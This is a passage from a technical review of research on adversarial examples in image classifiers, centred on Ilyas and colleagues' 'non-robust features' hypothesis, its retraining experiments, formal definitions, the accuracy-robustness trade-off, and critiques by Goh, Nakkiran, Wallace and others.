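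Tanay and Griffin had also attributed boundary tilting to overfitting. If the boundary tilts only because the network fits noise during training, an attack should move an image of a dog across it without making the image any more like a cat. The retraining results are strong evidence against noise as the main cause of the tilt, because the directions that PGD finds contain information about the classes. The results do not refute the geometric explanation, since a boundary can still lie very close to the images.

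Two newer theories also had trouble explaining this result. According to one, a space with thousands of dimensions can force any boundary between classes to pass close to most images, so no classifier could be robust. Ilyas and colleagues replied that researchers had already trained reasonably robust classifiers on these datasets. The theory also doesn't explain why training on images perturbed towards "cat" should help a network recognise real cats. According to the other theory, classifiers lack robustness because they have too little training data. Schmidt and colleagues had described a problem with $d$-dimensional inputs in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that robustness may need more data. But in their experiment, altered examples of one class worked as training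 data for another, which can happen in Schmidt and colleagues' model only if the attacker is strong enough to make any robust classifier impossible.

The linear explanation fits the retraining result better. An attack on a linear classifier changes the image along the classifier's weights, which reflect real differences between the classes, so a second linear classifier trained on the altered images could recover some of that direction. Together with Goodfellow and colleagues' account of transfer, this comes close to predicting the retraining result, although nobody seems to have drawn that conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues criticised the linear explanation on other grounds. They noted that some adversarial examples do not depend on the network being nearly linear, and that less linear networks had not turned out to be more robust.

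"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" proposes that photographs contain two kinds of pattern that predict the label. A small perturbation barely changes robust features, such as a visible snout or tail. It can reverse non-robust features, which are faint but real regularities in the data. Each altered dog image therefore has the robust features of a dog and the non-robust features of its target class. Standard training uses any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not people can see it.

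In a blog post, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a story about aliens who can see only 32 × 32 images, which they sort into ten classes that mean nothing to them. The aliens read a human paper about adversarial examples and cannot understand why the humans are surprised. They recognise the "meaningless" pattern that the humans added to a picture of a 2 as a well-known sign of a 4.

### Rebuilding photographs from a robust network's features

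If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make a network more robust without adversarial training. Nobody can list these features and delete them one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep.

They took a network's features to be the outputs of its penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the last step computes the class scores. Call this list $g(x)$ for an image $x$. To rebuild a photograph of a dog, they started from a different training photograph, chosen at random, perhaps of a truck. Gradient descent then changed the truck's pixels to solve

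$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

until the network's features for the new image $x_r$ nearly matched its features for the dog. The new image took the label "dog". For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1 but no other limit on the change.

Starting from a random photograph is meant to make the patterns that the robust network ignores useless for predicting the label. Those patterns should remain from the starting photograph, in this case the truck, which has nothing to do with the label. This assumes that gradient descent leaves them unchanged while it adjusts the others, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

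The result is the robust set ($\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R$). As a control, the team built another set in exactly the same way, but with the features of a standard network. Its images mostly look like the photographs they started from, so a person would say that the labels are wrong. The team also made both sets starting from random noise. Fresh networks then had standard training on each set, and the team tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs:

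| Training set | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust set, started from photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robust set, started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Control, started from photographs | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Control, started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the original photographs had given a robust accuracy of only 4.49% at the smaller budget. With the robust set, the same kind of training gave about 48%. The control shows that this is not a side effect of rebuilding the images. It also happens to be a stronger case of learning from images that look mislabelled: a network reached 87.68% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on pictures in which people mostly see the wrong object. (Unlike the random-target and fixed-target sets, these images had no perturbation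 budget.)

To check whether the attack was too weak, the team tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a different attack, and accuracy at ε = 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. Networks with other architectures gave similar results, so the rebuilt images do not just encode the parameters of the network that produced them.

The new networks were still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, which had 82.48% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.25. Part of this gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. Under attack at the same ε, a network trained on the robust set correctly classified 77.33% of its own training images, 62.49% of new images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% of ordinary test photographs.

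Engstrom and colleagues later used the robust set to argue against attributing adversarial vulnerability to any single part of standard training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design, because networks trained on that set with all of those parts still had some robustness. The researchers did not claim that the data are the only cause. Adversarial training also still played a part, because a network trained that way determined which features the images kept.

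### Transfer and learning across five architectures

If different networks learn the same non-robust features from the same data, that explains why adversarial examples transfer between them. An attack that reverses a feature in one network will mislead any other network that uses that feature. This leads to the testable prediction that a ResNet-50's adversarial examples should most often fool the architectures that learn the most when trained on them.

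Ilyas and colleagues tested five architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They trained each on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also trained each architecture in the standard way on the original data and measured its transfer rate, which is how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. Architectures with higher accuracy also had higher transfer rates. Accuracies were between 25% and 50%, and transfer rates were between 60% and 100%. The relationship held when the team counted only errors in which the fooled network output the attacker's target class.

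Five architectures are a small sample, and two of them are ResNets, one identical in design to the source. Some of the pattern could come from similarities between designs, and not only from features of the data that every design can learn. Another data point came from perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer. A network trained on those learned almost nothing useful for ordinary photographs, and Engstrom and colleagues reported that this result fell on the trendline of the original plot.

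### Replication and reception

The preprint appeared on 6 May 2019 and quickly drew attention outside the team's own field. The trade publication Synced covered it within ten days in *Adversarial Examples Aren’t Bugs, They’re Features* (2019). Reading groups also discussed it, including one at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where VanHoudnos presented it in June (*Journal Club Discussion*, 2019).

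The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the results and published six comments, with replies, that August. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced the retraining experiment with their own code. Both had been sceptical at first. Nobody in the discussion reported a failed replication.

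The size of the effect, though, depends on how one makes the adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the fixed-target experiment with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and attacks of only ten steps. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, five times the original, the fresh network gave the true label for 33.2% of ordinary test images and the shifted label for 27.3%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it gave the true label for 23.7% and the shifted label for 40.4%, so the visible rule had more influence than the faint patterns. Both true-label figures are well above the 10% expected from guessing.

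Nakkiran also worked out what the result means for security. Suppose someone perturbs every training photograph of a dog towards "frog" but keeps the correct label, "dog". Anyone checking the images by eye would find nothing wrong, but a network trained on them will tend to associate the faint frog patterns with the label "dog", and will then label real frogs as dogs. By symmetry with the original experiment, an attacker who did this to all ten classes of CIFAR-10 could make the network output the shifted label for 43.7% of ordinary images.

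Three reviewers assessed the paper by Ilyas and colleagues for NeurIPS, and two raised their scores after reading the team's replies. One praised "a very creative and thorough set of experiments" but wondered how sensitive the retraining result was to the budget ε. It could matter a good deal, judging by Nakkiran's figures, but the network and the number of attack steps also changed, so the effect of ε can't be isolated. Another reviewer complained that essential details, including the procedures for making the altered sets, were only in the appendices. This reviewer also questioned the claim that vulnerability is not inherently tied to standard training, and asked whether some ways of training might themselves be prone to produce non-robust features.

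*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later extended the account of non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested another possible cause of vulnerability, interference between features inside the network.

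## What exactly is a non-robust feature?

Ilyas and colleagues defined robust and non-robust features mathematically. The definition is short, and it was enough to predict the results of their experiments. But two commenters soon constructed functions that satisfy the definition but that hardly anyone would call patterns in the data.

### Useful, robustly useful, non-robust

Suppose there are only two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ from images to real numbers. It might measure how furry the object looks, or something nobody has a name for. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

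A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

This means $f$ tends to be high for one class and low for the other. If the two classes are equally common, the left side is the correlation between the feature and the label, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the left side is negative, the feature $-f$ is useful instead.

A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

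$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,$$

where inf stands for the lowest value that the attacker can reach within the budget. The inf is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a new perturbation for each image. The feature is robust if it still points to the correct class on average after the attacker has done the worst to every image.

A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. The attacker can push the average below zero, and the feature then points to the wrong class. For more than two classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes the feature less formally as becoming correlated with a different class under attack.

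The same feature can be robust at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and non-robust at 8/255. The definition is also coarse, since a feature whose correlation with the label drops from 0.9 to 0.01 under attack still counts as robust.

In this framework, a classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest training loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big].$$

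This loss does not include the second formula, which has the attacker in it. How much a feature lowers the loss depends only on its usefulness, so standard training does not favor features for being robust.

For linear features, the effect of an attack has a simple form, which Goh (2019) worked out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Let $f(x) = a\cdot x/s$, where $a$ is a list of weights and $s$ is the standard deviation of $a\cdot x$ over the data. Then

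$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{s}.$$

Here $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ budget and the ordinary length of $a$ for an ℓ2 budget. Goh calls the left side the feature's robust usefulness. A linear feature is fragile when its weights are large compared with how much its output varies over real images.

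### One strong signal and 3,072 weak ones

The definitions grew out of a toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ coordinates:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

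The strong coordinate $x_1$ equals the label most of the time. Each weak coordinate is almost pure noise, with a mean shifted very slightly towards the label.

Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 3{,}072$ (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.054$. The sign of one weak coordinate gives the right label only 52.2% of the time. Averaging all 3,072 keeps the mean 0.054 from zero but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.018$. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

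An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta \approx 0.108$ can shift all the weak coordinates against the label at once. This changes their mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so they look exactly like weak coordinates from the other class. Each shift is about a ninth of the noise in that coordinate, so nobody could detect it by looking at a single value. The strong coordinate is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.108 can't change its sign.

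| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness, ε = 2η | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 0.90 | 0.79 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak coordinate | 0.054 | −0.054 | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Average of all weak coordinates | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The average is clearly a useful, non-robust feature, because it is the best single predictor of the label and the attacker can reverse it completely. An individual weak coordinate fits the definition less clearly. Its usefulness, $3/\sqrt{d}$, shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows, and the definition requires usefulness bounded away from zero.

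### The trade-off theorem

A cleverer classifier might combine the strong and weak coordinates and get the benefits of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least $1-\tau$, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\tau.$$

With $p = 0.95$, this bound is $19\tau$, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy at most 76%.

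The reason is easiest to see by looking at the inputs for which the strong coordinate and the weak ones point to different classes. In ordinary data, this happens 5% of the time, and the classifier should then go with the weak coordinates. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes mistakes on 1% of inputs. Even if all of them fall within that 5%, it sides with the strong coordinate in at most a fifth of the conflicts. After the attack, the weak coordinates point to the wrong class, so conflicts make up 95% of the data and the strong coordinate is right in every one of them. The classifier can't tell these conflicts from the ordinary ones, because the inputs have exactly the same distribution. It therefore still sides with the strong coordinate at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (Mistakes on inputs without a conflict would help it less under attack, so 19% is the maximum.)

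The bound is tight. At $\tau = 0.05$ it gives 95%, which a classifier achieves by using the strong coordinate alone. More data would not help, because the argument applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly.

In this setting, Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed how training affects a support vector machine, a common kind of linear classifier, when $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ is at most 0.975. Standard training gives it over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives every weak coordinate a weight of zero, because under attack each contributes $\eta-\varepsilon$ on average, which is negative, so any weight on it would raise the loss. The classifier's accuracy is then $p$ with or without an attack. Attacks also transfer between two classifiers given standard training on separate samples, because both rely on the same weak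 coordinates.

To see whether anything like this happens with real images, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label. The adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation was below a cut-off that depended on $\varepsilon$. They then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is close to what the toy model predicts, though they note that some of the weak correlations may be chance patterns in a finite training set.

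Whether the theorem applies to photographs is less clear. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that in the CIFAR-10 training set, even the closest pair of images with different labels differs by 0.212 in some pixel value, about seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The paper also proved that if all images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate against every perturbation of size up to $r$. The toy problem doesn't meet this condition, because its Gaussian noise has no upper limit and its strong coordinate is sometimes wrong, so the two classes overlap.

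I think this means we can't read the theorem as a law about image classification. But the proof doesn't give anyone a robust network, because its classifier measures the distance from an input to every possible image of each class, and nobody has all those images. Non-robust features can also make a classifier vulnerable when there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training picks an equally accurate boundary that relies on the non-robust coordinate.

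### Two ways of measuring distance

In the toy problem, the strong and weak coordinates are separate from the start. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a more general problem in which fragility comes from the shape of the data. Each class is a Gaussian cloud:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\,\Sigma_*).$$

The clouds are centred on $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how far they spread in each direction. The learner computes maximum-likelihood estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the data, then predicts $\operatorname{sign}(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu)$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little, since a small difference there is good evidence about the class.

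The learned covariance $\Sigma$ defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a displacement $v$ relative to the data's spread and equals $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$. The limit on the attacker's perturbation uses the ℓ2 norm, which treats every direction alike. In a direction where the data varies little, a step that is tiny in the ℓ2 norm can be very large in the Mahalanobis distance, which the classifier uses.

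An example with two coordinates shows how large the mismatch can be. The wide coordinate has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the narrow one has class means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best classifier gives the narrow coordinate 20 times the weight of the wide one and is right 98.7% of the time. An adversarial ℓ2 step of 0.5, about a quarter of the distance between the two class centres, reduces its accuracy to about 1%.

 

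The theory also describes what adversarial training does to this classifier. It learns the true means, but for small enough budgets it replaces the true covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has the same spread in every direction, and $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With no attacker, $\lambda$ is infinite and the formula gives back $\Sigma_*$. (The proof uses a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.)

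The attacker in this model pushes each point away from the centre of its class, and gains most by moving it in directions where the class has little variance. The learner therefore trains on data with more variance in those directions than the real data, and gives them less weight. With $\lambda = 10$, the variance of the wide coordinate rises only from 1 to 1.19, while that of the narrow one rises from 0.01 to 0.137. The narrow coordinate now has 1.7 times the weight of the wide one, down from 20 times. Standard accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 91%, and accuracy after a step of 0.5 rises from about 1% to 63%.

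Adversarial training also rotates the boundary, reducing the angle between the classifier's most sensitive direction and the line joining the two centres from 76 degrees to 49. Ilyas and colleagues proved a worst-case version of this result. The standard classifier's boundary resembles the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described, but overfitting doesn't cause the tilt here, since the tilted boundary is the most accurate one possible.

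Another of their theorems measures the mismatch directly. Suppose the attacker has no fixed budget but pays a penalty for larger perturbations, at a rate $C$. If $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the variances of the data along the main axes of the cloud, the attack raises the standard classifier's loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2-1\right].$$

A direction with a small variance adds a very large term to the sum. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, so that the classifier's distance and the attacker's distance agree up to scale. The sum is still above zero then, so a perfect match reduces the vulnerability but doesn't remove it. The theorem uses a linear classifier and a loss that measures how well the Gaussians fit the data, not the error rate, so it illustrates the idea of a mismatch but doesn't measure the mismatch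 in a real network.

### Goh's contaminated feature

Goh looked for useful, non-robust features among linear features of CIFAR-10's frog and truck images. The natural candidates were the main directions in which the images vary, but none of these was both useful and non-robust, since the less robust ones were also less useful. Goh was, however, able to build features that were both.

One way to construct a non-robust feature, based on the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, is to add together all the features below some level of robustness, each with the sign that matches the label. The sum is useful and fragile, and Goh considers it the closest to what Ilyas's team had in mind.

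The other method mixes a robust, useful feature $r$ with a fragile feature $u$ that has no relation to the label. Suppose that $r$ has a usefulness of 0.8, that $u$ has a usefulness of 0 and is uncorrelated with $r$, and that the attacker can move $u$ by 3 without touching $r$. The mixture

$$f=\frac{r+u}{\sqrt2}$$

has a usefulness of $0.8/\sqrt2\approx0.57$. Under attack this falls by $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$, to about −1.56. (It can go below −1 because the attacked values no longer have variance 1.) By the definition, $f$ is a useful, non-robust feature. But everything useful in it comes from $r$, which the attack leaves alone, and everything fragile comes from $u$, which is noise. A network that relied on $f$ would have a flaw of its own, and its adversarial examples would contain nothing that helps to recognise the target class.

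Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition allows such mixtures, but replied that the retraining experiment rules them out. In the fixed-target set, an attack on $f$ would change only $u$. The part that carries real information, $r$, would still indicate the original class. A new network would therefore learn to connect $r$ with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs, but the networks in the experiment did not fail. Ilyas and colleagues make the same concession in their paper and describe the experimental findings as stronger than the definitions can express.

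The reply successfully defends the experiment, but it doesn't improve the definition. A reader still can't use the two formulas alone to tell a fragile pattern in the data from a robust pattern with noise added. Goh called finding a short definition that separates the two an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it was important future work.

### Does every dataset have non-robust features?

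Nakkiran went further and called the definition "vacuous", because every distribution has non-robust features in this sense, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same value on all the data.

A dataset of images that are each almost uniformly black or white shows how to build a twin. Pixel values are −1 for black and +1 for white, with random noise of up to 0.1 in each. Average brightness is a very robust feature, since its sign survives any change of less than 0.9 per pixel. Its twin equals average brightness when all of an image's pixel values lie within the noise range, and minus average brightness otherwise. Every image in the dataset lies within the range, so the twin is exactly as useful as the original. But among an image's 3,072 noisy values, at least one is almost certain to lie within 0.001 of the edge of the range. Moving that value by 0.001 takes the image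 out of the range and reverses the twin's sign.

The data give no reason to prefer the twin to plain brightness. The twin counts as a feature only because the definition accepts any function, including those that behave strangely on images that never occur. If every dataset has useful, non-robust features, then saying that CIFAR-10 has them explains nothing about CIFAR-10. The interesting claim is that networks learn such features in ordinary training, and that separately trained networks learn the same ones.

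Engstrom and colleagues answered other parts of Nakkiran's comment but not this criticism. The closest they came was to clarify that useful, non-robust functions can exist without any given model learning them, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn them. That is reasonable, but it means that a definition based on the data distribution and the budget must also specify which functions a model could plausibly learn.

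Measuring usefulness by correlation causes a smaller problem. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) compares a test based on class means with one that checks whether an attacker can make the feature's whole distribution for one class look like its distribution for the other. The two tests can give different results. If a measurement is always 0 for one class and is −1 or +1 equally often for the other, both means are 0 and the correlation is zero. Yet the classes are easy to tell apart, and an attacker who can change the measurement by at most 0.1 can't make them overlap.

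### Narrower definitions

Later researchers have mostly kept the formulas but restricted which functions count as features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* counts only the units in a network's penultimate layer as features. This excludes arbitrary twins, but it makes a feature a property of one trained network rather than of the data. A unit could also still be one of Goh's mixtures.

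Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derived their features from a mathematical description of extremely wide networks. For such networks, the architecture and training images determine the trained classifier, which can be written as a sum of as many functions as there are training images. They tested each function as a classifier on its own, measuring its accuracy instead of its correlation with the label. On CIFAR-10's cars and airplanes, many of the first 100 functions predicted the class well but failed under attack. This is more direct evidence of useful, non-robust features than the retraining experiment gives, though only for an idealised kind of network. But keeping only the robust functions did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust, so testing features individually is evidently not enough to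 determine how robust their sum will be.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that the original definition counts a feature as "useful" if it helps predict labels, without testing it on other tasks. They proposed scoring a feature by its worst result across several ways of training, including some that use no labels, relative to the results from ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.79 and non-robust ones 0.31. This test is stricter and measures something different, since a pattern can help a classifier without helping, for example, to fill in missing parts of an image.

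Researchers who need to know for certain which features are robust have to build the data themselves. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data in which strong signals stand in for robust features and weak signals for non-robust ones, and describes this as an approximation. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that in its models the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features, but leaves open how to identify them.

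Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, start from the adversarial example instead of the feature. They require a feature to be a statistical pattern in the data. To check for one, they run the original and altered images through four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. If the four networks' average output changes about as much as it would between two real images of the two classes, the attack has changed a feature of the data. If it hardly changes, they call the example an adversarial bug. The test assumes that networks trained from different starts learn much the same features, but they acknowledge that this will not hold for every architecture and dataset. They also suspect there is no sharp line between adversarial bugs and examples that use features of the data.

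## Does the retraining experiment prove that adversarial examples are features?

The retraining experiment proves that some adversarial examples are features, which is a weaker claim than the title of the 2019 paper. Critics soon offered other explanations for the result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images leaked visible features as well as faint ones. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network was copying the old one. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that almost always fool the network under attack, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing.

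### Leakage from visible features

When the target labels are chosen at random, an attack can give even visible features a slight correlation with the new labels, so the 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 might come partly from robust features.

To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks and used its ten class scores as features. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so Goh could calculate exactly how much any attack could change it. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the features passed two tests of robustness. Each feature's correlation with at least one class did not become negative even under the worst perturbation, and for at least 80% of test images, no perturbation within the budget changed the classifier's answer.

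Goh then trained a second linear classifier on the altered images, using only these ten numbers for each image. On ordinary test photographs it scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set.

Goh's first figure, 23.5%, should be compared with 63.3%, the accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used. Goh describes it as "out of 88%", but the 87.9% they reported was for Restricted ImageNet. The leakage looks more serious with the correct figure. After subtracting the 10% that guessing would score, the ten features account for 13.5 of 53.3 percentage points, or about a quarter of what the network learned, compared with about a sixth if 88% is used.

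Goh calls this a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might recover more. The bound could also be too high, because Goh checked the features at a budget of 0.25, but the attack that made the training images had a budget of 0.5. A feature can be robust at the smaller budget and non-robust at the larger one.

The control in which Ilyas and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network gives a similar estimate. Attacking such a network mostly changes robust features, so the fresh networks' scores of 25.2% and 5.8% roughly indicate how much a network can learn from robust features alone.

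The fixed-target set provides much stronger evidence. Its visible features point consistently to the wrong class, and Goh's classifier did worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy on this set. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed it partly because they worried about leakage.

A later version of the random-target experiment also leaves less room for leakage. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) drew each target only from the nine wrong classes, so every label was wrong. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. Before the attack, the feature averages 0 among images labelled "dog", since none of them shows a dog, and 0.11 among the other images, since one in nine does. The attack would have to raise the feature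 by more than 0.11 among images labelled "dog" to make it positively correlated with that label. The new network, a WideResNet, still scored 77.1% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. With fixed targets it scored 42.8%, close to the original result.

### Copying the first network

Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody has altered the images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on test images, and used it to label all 50,000 training images. He then discarded every image the network had labelled correctly, leaving 18,768 with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these scored 49.7% on ordinary test photographs, compared with 43.7% for the fixed-target set.

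In the next experiment, Wallace trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, where it classified 99.1% of the handwritten digits correctly, and ran it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The network had only digit labels, so it might label a dress "8". Wallace then trained a new network on the clothing pictures with these labels. Although the new network was trained without any images of digits, it classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly, or 94.5% when Wallace first rescaled the clothing pictures to match the mean and variance of the digits.

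Wallace sees these as unusual cases of distillation, a standard technique for training one network to imitate another's outputs. The label "8" on a picture of a dress carries information about the network that assigned it, even though the picture doesn't show what an 8 looks like. To reproduce thousands of such labels, a new network has to compute something similar to what the first one computes. On this account, the retraining experiment shows that one network can learn to imitate another by training on its mistakes, and the perturbations are only one way of producing those mistakes.

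Copying doesn't even require a pattern in the original data. Wallace scattered 32 points at random over a square, gave each a random label from two classes, and trained a small network until it had memorised all of them. He then moved each point by up to 0.12 in each coordinate until its predicted class changed, and trained a second network on the moved points with the opposite labels. The second network nevertheless gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

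Engstrom and colleagues replied that the retraining experiment works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second network can't be recovering the first one's parameters. It can only be copying features, as they had claimed. If the first network's adversarial examples relied on features that are useless for classifying new images, copying those features wouldn't help the second network classify them either.

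I think this reply is right about what the second network's accuracy shows. In Wallace's example with random points, the second network could recover only what the first had memorised. No network could predict the labels of new points, because the labels were random. But Ilyas and colleagues tested the second network on photographs that neither network had trained on. Copying explains how the information got from one network to the other, but the first network must have learned something about real photographs for the second to do well on new ones.

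Wallace's experiments also don't show whether the copied features are robust. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network could learn the same association from the mislabelled horse, and a green background is easy to see. In the fixed-target set, every dog is labelled "frog" whatever its background, so visible resemblance can't explain the result in the same way.

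Engstrom and colleagues also doubted that one network can always learn to copy another from enough of its labels. About $d+1$ random points with their labels are enough to recover a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, but large neural networks are so flexible that many different ones can agree on every image in a training set and disagree elsewhere. They cited a failed attempt by Milli and colleagues to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise.

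Kumano and colleagues found something similar when they added adversarial perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. A new network trained on the perturbed noise scored about 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, and 28% to 33% on MNIST, depending on the norm. Training a new network on labels that match the first network's answers therefore does not guarantee that it will copy the first network. Kumano and colleagues suggested that noise may be too different from photographs for a network to learn features that work on both.

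### What a perturbation contains, in theory

Kumano and colleagues gave the first mathematical explanation of why the retraining experiment can work. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for an unlimited time on images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with labels $y_n=\pm1$. They also assumed that the images are nearly orthogonal, which means that multiplying two different images value by value and adding up the results gives a number close to zero. An earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues then says that the network classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of

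$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

where the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights and $\langle x_n,z\rangle$ is the product just described. The network compares $z$ with every training image and lets each one vote for its own label.

The fastest way to change this sum is to move along the direction

$$u=\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

This is a weighted sum of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus for the other. It contains information about the whole training set, though it may look like noise to a person. An attack on image $x_n$ with target $t_n=\pm1$ produces $x_n+\varepsilon t_n u$.

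Now train a new network on these altered images and their target labels. If they are also nearly orthogonal, the same theorem applies, with new weights $\lambda'_n$. Since $t_n^2=1$, the sum for the new network splits into two parts:

$$\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n+\varepsilon t_n u,\,z\rangle=\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle+\varepsilon\,\langle u,z\rangle\sum_n\lambda'_n.$$

The first part comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. With random targets, about half of its terms have the wrong sign, so they mostly cancel. The second part comes from the perturbations. It has the same sign as the first network's output, and its terms all add up because each perturbation points towards its assigned label. For a typical new image, which resembles many training images a little and none of them strongly, the second part outgrows the first as $N$ increases. The new network then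 classifies the image the same way as the first.

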